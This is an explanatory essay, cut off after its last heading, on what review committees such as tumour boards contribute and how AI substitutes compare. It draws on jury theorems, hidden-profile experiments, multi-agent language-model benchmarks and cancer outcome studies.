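# What Is Lost When Committee Review Is Automated

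## What review committees do and how a group can catch an error

A review committee is a group of people who examine a decision before it takes effect. Tumour boards recommend cancer treatment, research ethics committees approve or refuse studies on people, juries return verdicts, and company risk reviewers decide whether a new product can launch. Most of these groups meet and argue before they decide. Some institutions now give part of this work to AI systems, so it matters what the meetings contributed.

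At a hospital in the north of England, a tumour board (a regular meeting of cancer specialists that recommends treatment for individual patients, known in Britain as a multidisciplinary team or MDT meeting) discussed an 87-year-old man with throat cancer. The man was not in the room, which is normal. A surgeon said that he was a straightforward person who would probably cope well with the diagnosis, and that he needed a lot of radiotherapy. When an oncologist asked his age, the surgeon gave it and added that he was "a very good 87". The team recommended the more radical treatment. Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues (2016) recorded the exchange, one of many from 35 such meetings at three centres, in *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient*. They thought the remark both gave the team a fuller picture of the man and steered them towards aggressive treatment. Colleagues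 who had never met him had no way to check it.

The remark could matter because the team deliberated. Deliberation is discussion in which members exchange information and reasons, and may change their minds, before the group decides. Aggregation combines separate judgements by vote or average, without discussion. If each specialist had read the file alone and sent in a vote, nobody would have heard that this was a good 87 or been swayed by the phrase. Many committees do both, with members discussing the case and revising their judgements before they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats these as separate phases, which is useful because some of the benefits people credit to meetings come from combining votes.

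### The functions claimed for a committee

In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a cinema manager by a five-person jury in an obscenity case. Justice Harry Blackmun used research on small groups to explain why five jurors were too few. In a larger group, he wrote, individual prejudices tend to offset one another, and someone is more likely to remember each important piece of evidence or to make the contribution that solves the problem.

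The point about prejudices is an example of a broader claim that separate errors cancel out. If one doctor overrates surgery and another underrates it, their combined judgment is closer to the truth than either doctor's alone.

Memory for evidence is part of a different function, in which members pool what each alone knows. On a tumour board this includes tacit patient information, such as frailty, home circumstances or wishes, that someone who has met the patient knows but has not written in the file. Taylor, Finnegan-John and Green (2014), in *No decision about me without me*, cite research showing that teams which ignore such information can delay care by recommending treatment that is inappropriate or that the patient will not accept. Experiments with hidden profiles (tasks in which the right option appears only when members share what each alone knows) have shown that members may not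 mention the information they have.

A dissenter can also make a group reconsider. The dissenter may believe the minority view (authentic dissent) or argue it on instruction (assigned dissent), and the two may have different effects. Whether a group contains an authentic dissenter is partly luck. By the figures in Blackmun's opinion, a view that 10% of the community holds will be missing from 28.2% of juries of twelve and 53.1% of juries of six. People in a minority also hold out more often when they have at least one ally, which they seldom do in small groups.

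But disagreement does not always lead to a second look. One of the boards that Hamilton and colleagues observed split over a 55-year-old man with tonsil cancer. Some members wanted major surgery and others wanted chemoradiotherapy. In the recorded exchange, they argued about whether the patient should have to hear both options from doctors who disagreed, and did not go back over the merits of the treatments.

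Committee review also involves accountability, the expectation that an identifiable person must explain a decision and may bear consequences for it. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services' *IRB review of research* (2020) and the provisions around it cover research ethics committees (institutional review boards, or IRBs). They require a list of each committee's members by name, with their degrees, experience and expected contributions to deliberations. A committee that rejects a study must give the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond. Members share accountability for the committee's decisions, and it is unclear whether sharing strengthens or weakens it.

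Committees have two more functions that are easy to forget because neither makes the answer more accurate. One is the power to refuse or delay. An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or say no. Under a Food and Drug Administration rule, *Review by institution* in the eCFR (the continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), the institution's officials may block a study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not approved. *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, also in the eCFR, lets the committee halt a study already under way if the study breaks the committee's requirements or brings unexpected serious harm to participants.

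Under the rules, one experienced member may review and approve certain low-risk studies and minor changes alone, but only the full meeting can disapprove them. An AI system's recommendation, however good, has no such authority unless someone grants it. A system that answers in seconds also removes the wait for a decision, along with any second thoughts the wait allowed.

The other is acceptance by the people the decision affects. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) asked 264 people online to rate the fairness of a legal decision and varied what they learned about who made it. Participants who believed the judge was an AI rated the procedure, and the way it treated people, as significantly less fair. These participants were onlookers, and someone who has just lost a case may care about other things. Still, the result concerns how the decision was made, so a more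 accurate system would not automatically change it.

Juries seek acceptance partly through their membership. In *Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, Calabresi, Diamond and other jury scholars (2026) ask the Supreme Court to require twelve jurors in criminal trials. Their brief lists five jury functions that the Court treated as essential in 1970, including reliable fact-finding and representing a fair cross-section of the community. A jury could get every verdict right and still fail to represent the community fairly.

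### What a vote achieves without a meeting

Of all these functions, the cancelling of errors is the one with a theorem behind it. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785. A group faces two options, one of which is correct. Each member votes, and the majority wins. Condorcet's jury theorem rests on two assumptions: every member has the same probability $p$ of voting correctly, with $p$ above one half, and the members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Given both, the chance of a correct majority rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, which avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For a group of $n$ members it is

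$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which adds up the probability of every outcome in which more than half the members are right.

Suppose that each member is right 80% of the time. With three members, all three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$. The majority is therefore correct 89.6% of the time. With eleven members, the figure is about 98.8%. Majority voting has reduced the error rate from one in five to roughly one in 86 without any discussion among the members.

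These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If members are right only 40% of the time, as can happen on a deceptive class of cases, adding members makes the majority less accurate. It is right 35.2% of the time with three members and only 24.7% with eleven. If each of eleven members is right 80% of the time but they all err on the same cases, the majority is also right 80% of the time, so ten of the members are redundant.

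Votes on real committees are only partly independent, even when ballots are secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never influence each other still share evidence, training and ways of framing the question. For example, two radiologists in separate rooms are looking at the same scan. If one scan in twenty misleads most radiologists, even a very large panel will be wrong in about one case in twenty.

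The theorem also applies only when a correct answer exists before the group votes, as it does when the question is whether a tumour has spread. But whether the man with tonsil cancer should have had surgery depends partly on what he was willing to lose to be rid of the disease, and doctors cannot settle that by voting.

Combining judgments works well in medicine when the question has a factual answer. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined independent readings of mammograms into a single decision on whether to recall the patient for more tests, which is close to Condorcet's set-up. A simple majority rule caught more cancers than single radiologists did.

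Diagnosis is messier because there are far more than two options. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used 1,572 online teaching cases that 2,069 doctors and medical students had solved, each working alone. They merged the solvers' ranked lists, giving a first-choice diagnosis a weight of 1, a second choice ½, a third ⅓, and so on. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Pooling two people's lists raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over individuals. Groups of nine doctors from outside the relevant specialty scored 85.5% on cases where individual specialists in that field scored 66.3%.

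Scoring the top three diagnoses is generous, but groups of nine were still 19.7 points ahead in a stricter test that allowed one diagnosis per person and one for the group. The bigger limitation is that these were teaching cases. An author had already selected and written up the relevant history and test results, and the solvers, who had not met the patient, had no observations of their own to add.

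### What discussion has to add

Hamilton and colleagues cite an estimate of £50 million a year for preparing all of Britain's tumour board meetings and another £50 million for attending them. If combining separate votes cancels out individual errors for much less money, deliberation is worth the extra expense only if it serves the other functions or corrects mistakes that a vote would only confirm.

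Discussion can correct an error that most of a group makes, at least on some problems. Suppose a candy and a baguette cost €1.10 together, and the baguette costs €1 more than the candy. The candy costs five cents, but ten cents is the tempting answer. If most people choose ten cents, a majority vote will give that answer, and a bigger group will give it more reliably. In a discussion, one person who sees the right answer can show the others why it is right.

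Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, describe an earlier experiment on logical and mathematical problems. Most members had the right answer in only 3 of 12 groups after thinking alone, and in all 12 after discussion. Mercier and Claidière also gave problems to 1,958 visitors at science fairs in French towns, in groups that averaged 59 people. On problems with a demonstrable answer, discussion improved both individual answers and the group's vote. On factual estimates, such as the number of elevators in the Empire State Building, discussion improved individual answers, but the aggregate sometimes improved and sometimes stayed the same.

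Results for pairs are similar. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* found that discussion beat averaging when estimates could range very widely, because partners caught each other's egregious errors. When the possible range was naturally narrow, pairs who wrote down independent estimates before talking did about as well as a plain average.

A tumour board faces both kinds of problem. If a surgeon has misread a pathology report, a colleague can point to the line. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way that an 87-year-old is fit enough for six weeks of radiotherapy. On a question like that, a confident remark may make the members' judgments less independent without improving them much, but it may also be true and the most useful contribution to the discussion.

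### The three forms of AI substitute

The AI systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Given a patient's file and a request for a recommendation, a language model writes one, with reasons. It bases the recommendation on its training, the file, and whatever else it can get through searches or questions. If nobody wrote down that the man was in good shape for 87, the model won't have that information unless somebody supplies it, with or without being prompted.

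The simplest substitute for a committee is a single model that reads the case and answers. It may be more accurate than any one member, but when it is wrong, there are no other votes to overrule it.

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge, who may be a person or another model. For the tonsil cancer, one system would argue for surgery and the other for chemoradiotherapy, and each would have a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case. Because the dissent is assigned, it occurs in every debate, even when there is no good argument for one of the answers.

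A model panel consists of several models, or several copies of one, that review the same case and then vote or discuss it. Organisations increasingly use such panels for fact checking and code review, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), although language models often err on the same cases, which weakens Condorcet's guarantee. Researchers sometimes use the word "debate" for panels too. For example, the "multi-agent debate" in *SLMJury* (2026) is a model panel whose members discuss a case among themselves.

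For each function, in each setting, we need to ask whether the human committee performs it and whether the substitute can. If we ask only about the AI, we may end up comparing it with what a committee is supposed to do rather than what it does. *Team functioning across different tumour types*, a study of tumour boards at a Swiss cancer centre, found that the meetings gave too little attention to patients' preferences and other illnesses, even though in most cases someone present knew the patient personally. A model working from the file alone would lack that person's knowledge, but the knowledge was also missing from many of those discussions.

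## Experiments on pooling information that only one member holds

Since the 1980s, psychologists have run laboratory experiments that produce failures like the one at the Swiss cancer centre. Their groups are mostly students or online volunteers working on made-up problems. But unlike anyone watching a real tumour board, the experimenter knows which option is best on all the evidence and which member holds each piece of it.

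### The hidden-profile design

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked university students to act as a political caucus and pick the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the strongest profile, with eight attributes that other students had rated as positive, four as neutral and four as negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative attributes.

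In some groups of four, everyone read the complete profiles. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and each member got a different two. The researchers did the reverse for B, showing each member all four good points and one bad one. In this arrangement, called a hidden profile, every member had reason to prefer B, although the four of them together had all the information needed to see that A was better.

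Of the 18 groups with complete profiles, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion can also make matters worse. In the version that favoured B, 61% of members preferred B before they talked and 75% did afterwards. This happened even though the instructions mentioned that other members might have different information.

The researchers had expected disagreement to help. In a second version of the divided condition, they arranged the facts so that half of each group would lean towards B and half towards C, which might have pushed members to look harder. These groups chose A no more often than those in the first version. All seven of the divided groups that chose A happened to start with at least two members who already preferred him, so it isn't clear that any group discovered him by pooling facts.

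A vote without a meeting would also have failed here, because most members start out favoring the wrong option. The hidden profile is one of the cases where deliberation should be worth the effort.

In a meta-analysis of 65 studies of this kind, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports from the same meta-analysis that the amount of unique information a group brought out correlated with the quality of its decision at $r = 0.56$, a large effect. The extent to which the group concentrated on unique information correlated at only $r = 0.25$. Mentioning a fact at all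 seems to matter more than dwelling on it, although these are correlations and groups that pool well may also reason well.

In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts all three members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

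### Medical teams

Medical teams show the same pattern. Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, formed 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. Before meeting, each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some facts were on all three tapes and some on only one. In half the cases, the correct diagnosis depended on facts from a single tape, and the teams misdiagnosed those cases significantly more often.

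Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, studied teams of three physicians and found that pooling unshared information made diagnoses more accurate, while pooling shared information did not. An earlier experiment by Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), published under the same main title, found that team leaders repeated more case information than other members did, and that they repeated unshared facts at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. A good chair may therefore repeat a fact that a colleague mentioned once and the group passed over, but can't do this for facts that nobody has mentioned.

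All three experiments used hypothetical patients, and the 2000 experiment used teams assembled for it. An established team might do better, because its members know roughly who knows what. Nicholson and colleagues list making clear to the group who knows what as one of the few remedies that have improved both information sharing and the decision.

### Why groups dwell on shared facts

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. A fact that one member holds then has a 30% chance of coming up. If all four members hold it, the chance is

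$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 0.76.$$

Stasser and Titus's biased sampling model combines two tendencies. Facts that several members know are more likely to come up, even if nobody is lazy or biased, because more people can mention them. Members also tend to remember and bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, the shared facts favour the wrong option, so both tendencies push the group towards it.

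Once mentioned, shared facts are also repeated more often than unshared ones. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people's failure to correct for this repetition, which makes the same fact heard from three colleagues feel like three pieces of evidence.

Announcing preferences early also makes hidden profiles harder to solve. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the other members' preferences, and 28% when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they exchanged preferences first. A chair who opens by asking what everyone thinks the committee should do is probably making a mistake.

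Even sharing all their information would not be enough for people to choose well, because once members have a favourite, they judge new facts by whether they fit it. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would still miss the best option.

Payment and accountability have both had disappointing results as incentives. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave the candidates' attributes explicit ratings and paid participants for finding the best candidate, but groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. In another of the experiments that Nicholson and colleagues review, making a group accountable to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision. This casts some doubt on the idea that accountability makes committees more careful, at least when nobody knows which fact is missing.

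Changes to procedure have worked better. Groups exchanged information better and made better decisions when they ranked every option, or when they included a member who preferred a different option from the start. Assigning each member a candidate to argue for brought out more unshared facts but did not improve decisions. Nicholson and colleagues tested their own remedy on a hiring task, asking groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong, explain why, and then reconsider. This improved both the exchange of information and the quality of the decision.

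### Four language models and an evacuation

A model panel can have the same problem if its members hold different information, as when one model reads the scans and another reads the clinic letters. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, to test this. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments on people, and kept 57 of 200 that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 answered it correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's share.

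In one of the tasks the researchers wrote themselves, four community leaders must choose where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City is across a bridge and has hotels ready with supplies, that East Town is through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill can be reached by a driveway or walking trails and has a usable school that lacks privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the trails. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst of the three.

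Each leader also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The first knows that the river is just below the bridge. That is worrying, but the bridge is still open.
- The second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. This matters only if the river is already high.
- The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, which sounds like good news for East Town.
- The fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the supply truck, but not where the truck was.

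The first two facts together imply that the bridge is about to flood, which rules out West City. The last two imply that the fire is on the tunnel route, which rules out East Town. That leaves North Hill, where the mudslide has closed the trails but not the driveway. No single fact is enough to rule out an option, and a leader who has only one fact from a pair has little reason to think it important.

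Li and colleagues first gave three tasks, including a version of this one, to 24 groups of four people and to groups of four GPT-4.1 models. The people chatted by text for 15 minutes, and each earned a dollar for a correct final answer, plus another if the whole group got it right. The score is the share of members who chose the correct option.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
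|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 groups | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 reasoned better than the people when it had all the facts, but did worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and about a third of it for the models. The comparison covers only three tasks and 24 human groups, so I would not rely on the exact difference between the human score of 38.5% and the model score of 23.3%. The human score is also low, so these volunteers set a low standard for an automated committee to beat.

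On the full benchmark, Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups scored an average of 30.1% after discussion, while single models with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's score, and larger GPT-5 models were not clearly better in groups than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-Mini.

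The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of tasks. The researchers discarded any generated task that a member could usually solve alone, but not all real cases are hidden profiles. The models also worked under conditions that would hamper anyone, since nobody told them that their information differed and the prompt asked for only one or two sentences per turn.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report results for two newer models, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, in *Consilience*. When the models simply took turns to speak, groups of the Pro version got 43.1% of HiddenBench tasks right, compared with 95.4% for the same model given all the facts. Most of the difficulty with pooling information therefore remains in at least one 2026 model.

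### Where the models go wrong

A group can fail because its members don't share their facts or because they can't put the facts together. Li and colleagues separated these two causes on a sample of 18 tasks. In one condition, Reveal-All, the software attached all of a model's facts to its first message. In another, an extra model acted as secretary and summarised what the group had disclosed in each round.

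The experiments also included a short procedure that did not require any model to disclose everything. For two rounds, each model shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each model then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
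| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

These models nearly always use the facts correctly once they have been raised in discussion. Their problem is failing to raise them, which is narrower than the human problem, because people often stick with their first preference even after hearing the evidence against it.

The starting scores in this test are unusually low. GPT-4.1 groups averaged 3.7% on this sample, compared with 32.1% across the benchmark's 58 four-member tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3%, compared with 55.0%. Either the sample was unusually hard or the baseline discussions ran differently. The improvement from 3.7% to 80.0% is therefore probably larger than the procedure would produce on the full benchmark, though 80.0% is a good score on any of these tasks.

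Telling the models to share information was much less effective than making them share it. On the three original tasks, telling members that they had different information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Longer discussions didn't reliably help. Accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with fifteen, then fell to 13.3% with twenty.

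Larger groups gained less from discussion. It added 34.8 percentage points for groups of three and 0.6 points for groups of seven. The decline was uneven, with groups of six gaining more than groups of five, and there were only five tasks at each of the larger sizes. Still, adding models to a panel to cover more documents will probably leave more facts unmentioned, unless the procedure prompts the models to share them.

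Li and colleagues also prompted some members of a four-model group to take an adversarial stance. With one adversarial member, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but it was only 34.2% with two and 24.2% with three. One adversarial member cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6% and raised GPT-5-Mini's from 0% to 27.8%.

These figures appear to come from the three original tasks, so they could differ on a broader set. The opposite effects on GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash make some sense. GPT-4.1 groups tended to agree too early, and a devil's advocate kept the discussion open. Gemini-2.5-Flash groups were already finding the facts on these tasks, and a devil's advocate hindered them. An organisation that adds one to its panel would have to test it on the model it uses, and again when it changes models.

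### Choosing who speaks next

The *Consilience* method of Babu and colleagues replaces a fixed speaking order with a controller that watches the discussion and decides what should happen next. At each turn, every model reports how probable it thinks each answer is. The controller combines these reports with features of the conversation into a score, where lower is better:

$$J = w_H H + w_D D + w_R R - w_G G + w_C C + w_P P.$$

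$H$ is the group's uncertainty, $D$ is disagreement between members, $R$ is how much the last message repeated, $G$ is how much new evidence it added, and $C$ is the length of the conversation. $P$ is a penalty for premature consensus, which applies when the group is more than 70% confident early on even though the last message added little. The $w$ terms are fixed weights.

The controller can ask a member to challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, offer a new fact, or speak up after saying little. It asks the member whose beliefs differ most from the group average to challenge or clarify. It asks the member who has spoken least to do the other two, assuming that this member is the most likely to know something the group hasn't heard.

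Before acting, the system simulates each available intervention and calculates the regret of the proposed one, which is how much worse it would leave $J$ than the best alternative would. If the regret is above a threshold, the system switches to the best alternative. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest regret from $n$ earlier discussions, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. As long as new discussions resemble the earlier ones, the regret of a new proposal will fall within the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee applies only to $J$, and a group can do very well on $J$ while still reaching the wrong answer.

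The best version of the controller, which used simple hand-written rules, averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when the models took turns. It beat both a small trained network and a language model in the same role, and averaged 13 points more than single models given all the facts. Babu and colleagues suggest that models may integrate evidence better when it arrives in stages than all at once.

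The controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the scores for turn-taking and full information are consistent with a set of 65 tasks, so the two probably come from different sets and may not be fully comparable. On a second benchmark of travel-planning problems, the gain was smaller, from 49.8% for taking turns to 66.8% for the best controller.

Removing the interventions one at a time gave the most useful result for designing a panel. Accuracy on this kind of task fell most without the step that brings in quiet members, and it also fell substantially without the request for new facts. Removing challenges had a modest effect, and removing clarification had hardly any.

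### A model as facilitator for people

People could still make the decision while a model runs the meeting. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* with 1,475 people in 281 groups, and preregistered their main hypothesis and analysis. Each group had five decision makers and ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Across all 30 facts, counting each good one as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on the facts each member could see, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

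Some groups had no help, and others got a single message at the start that encouraged them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The facilitators had no facts about the cities. Their job was to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and replied when someone addressed it.

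Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. They mentioned 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, who had no significant effect. GPT-4o addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, and some participants found this annoying. The human facilitators were ordinary volunteers, so a professional might have done better.

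| | Every member added a fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

None of this produced a statistically significant improvement in the decisions (last column), but Alsobay and colleagues had chosen the number of groups to detect a change in facts mentioned, so they could have missed a modest effect on decisions. The last two columns show that members mentioned enough facts to put Eldoron ahead on a simple count in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o, yet only 23% of all the groups with GPT-4o chose it. Facts about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron were.

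The researchers used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and kept it from giving an opinion. A newer model allowed to say "on your own facts, Eldoron is ahead" might change more decisions, but it would then be doing part of the committee's judging as well as running its meeting.

### Facts that nobody brought

A single model that reads every document has no pooling problem. If the file contains all the relevant facts, splitting it among several models creates one. Human committees are less able to avoid the problem, because no specialist has the time to read everything or the training to interpret it all.

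But every task in HiddenBench gives each necessary fact to at least one participant. Without the leader who knows about the dam, the other three could share everything they have, reason perfectly, and still wrongly choose West City. They would conclude that the fire has closed the tunnel, that the bridge is still above water, and that West City has hotels and supplies. Forced disclosure wouldn't help them, nor would a dissenter or a controller that calls on whoever has been quiet.

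*Zoom and its Discontents*, which concerns group decisions in children's heart care, gives the patient's current wellbeing as an example of something that only one member may know. That member may be the clinician who saw the patient last week. If a hospital replaces the meeting with models and the clinician has not written the fact down, the models cannot recover it by any method of discussion, so someone has to ask the clinician. GPT-4o's success in getting quiet people to speak suggests that a model could ask, provided that the clinician is still part of the process and the model asks about the right thing.

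## What tumour boards catch and what they miss

Researchers watching a real tumour board can't tell what its members have left unsaid, so they instead check whether the board changed the plan, whether its patients lived longer, what members mentioned about each patient, and whether the patient received the recommended treatment.

### From referral form to clinic

Soukup, Murtagh and colleagues filmed boards for breast, bowel and gynaecological cancer at three English hospitals (*Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*, 2021). The breast cancer board had 15 members: four surgeons, two oncologists, two radiologists, a pathologist, five specialist nurses and an administrative coordinator. Its meetings lasted 66 minutes on average and covered 26 patients, or about two and a half minutes per patient.

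A patient joins the list when a clinician sends a referral form. Some clinicians ask the radiologist or pathologist a specific question on the form, and others only ask for a review. The coordinator gathers the files, and the specialists prepare the scans and tissue results. This stage often goes wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026) surveyed 1,455 people who attend British tumour boards. 44% complained of referral forms without enough detail, and 40% complained of pathology results that were not available.

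At the meeting, a surgeon usually introduces the patient. The radiologist shows the scans and the pathologist describes the tumour, and either may disagree with the original report. Members discuss the options, and a surgeon or oncologist states the recommendation for the coordinator to record. In two of the 24 discussions that Soukup and colleagues analysed closely, nobody stated the recommendation aloud.

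After a tumour board meets, a member of the team sees the patient. Hamilton and colleagues followed the cases of head and neck cancer patients from the meeting into the clinic. According to a summary by NIHR, the British research funder that paid for the study, the boards discussed several treatments but tended to settle on the one doctors thought had the best outcome. One surgeon wanted the options ranked "slightly irrespective of the patient's wishes". The clinician then usually presented the board's choice, often with little information about the alternatives, and the patient usually accepted it. Some of these patients might have preferred a shorter life in which they could still speak or swallow.

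### Changes to the diagnosis and the plan

Boards often change the plan a patient's doctor brings to them. Kočo, Weekenstroo and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice*, reviewed 41 studies of four common cancers. Fourteen compared plans before and after the meeting, and the share that changed ranged from 1.6% to 58%. The average was 16% for colorectal cancer, 27% for prostate cancer and 53% for lung cancer.

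Some changes come from rereading the evidence. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* describes a study by Newman and colleagues of 149 patients referred to an American breast cancer clinic. The clinic's board changed the interpretation of the imaging for 67 of them and of the pathology for 43, and recommended different surgery for 77. *The effect of multidisciplinary team care on cancer management* describes a similar study of urological cancers diagnosed elsewhere, in which the board at a larger institution changed the diagnosis in 23% of bladder cases and 17% of kidney cases.

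These patients had moved to a specialist centre, where experts in their cancer looked at the scans and slides again. A specialist radiologist working alone would presumably have caught many of the same errors. For a misread scan, most of the benefit probably comes from a second reader, which doesn't require a meeting.

Counts of changed plans don't show which changes were improvements, but one colorectal study in Kočo and colleagues' review does show which plans were more likely to change. The board altered 45.5% of the plans that doctors had called tentative and 9.6% of those they had called definitive. The doctors had a fair idea of which patients needed the board's help, but the board still changed some plans they were confident about.

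### Survival in Glasgow and in veterans' hospitals

If tumour boards improve decisions, their patients should live longer. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Glasgow. In the early 1990s, breast cancer survival differed between the city's hospitals, and the hospital with the highest survival was already using a multidisciplinary team. The health board introduced such teams across its area in October 1995, while surgeons in neighbouring areas continued to decide treatment alone.

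*Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012) compared 13,722 women from the two areas. The table shows the share who had not died of breast cancer within five years of diagnosis.

| | Diagnosed before October 1995 | Diagnosed from October 1995 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| Rest of the west of Scotland | 73.6% | 75.9% |

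After adjustment for age, deprivation and year of diagnosis, breast cancer mortality in Glasgow went from 11% higher than in neighbouring areas to 18% lower. Treatment was improving everywhere in the 1990s, so this comparison with neighbouring areas is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after study.

The weekly meeting was only one of several changes made together. A surgeon who did more than 50 breast cancer operations a year led each of the five new teams. The teams followed guidelines written by the surgeon whose patients had lived longest, and they audited their results. Doctors outside the five centres who operated on only a few patients had to stop treating breast cancer. Before the changes, five-year survival at one Glasgow hospital was 36.7%. Afterwards, it was between 78.5% and 80.2% at all five remaining hospitals.

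Kesson and colleagues doubt that specialist surgery explains the whole improvement, because many Glasgow women already had specialist surgeons before 1995. The other possible causes are the guidelines, the audits and the meetings, and the study can't separate their effects. The benefit was concentrated in women over 65. The researchers suggest that the guidelines, which set no age limits, may have given doctors more confidence to treat older women actively. If so, part of the improvement came from the written guidelines.

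Keating, Landrum and Lamont (2012) found little benefit in American hospitals for military veterans. They surveyed 138 hospitals, a quarter of which had no tumour board, and compared them on 27 measures of treatment and survival. Seven measures were associated with having a board, several of them in an unexpected direction. At the usual 5% threshold, 27 comparisons would produce one or two differences by chance on average. When the researchers used a stricter threshold to allow for this, only one difference remained.

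According to The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Little Association of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards with Measures of Care*, about 62% of patients with limited-stage small-cell lung cancer received both chemotherapy and radiotherapy at hospitals with a tumour board, compared with 28% at hospitals without one. A meeting could plausibly increase the use of this treatment, which needs two kinds of oncologist to cooperate. One-year survival for small-cell lung cancer as a whole was nearly the same with or without a board, at 25% to 27%.

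A comparison like this could easily miss a real benefit. Keating and colleagues recorded whether a hospital had a board, so they treated good and bad boards alike and included patients whom the board had never discussed. If a board discussed only a third of a hospital's patients, any benefit to those patients would look a third as large in the hospital's average. Most of the measures also concerned standard treatments that a competent doctor would recommend without a board. Keating suggests in *Expert Point of View* that boards may be particularly helpful for more complex decisions.

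### Why other survival studies settle little

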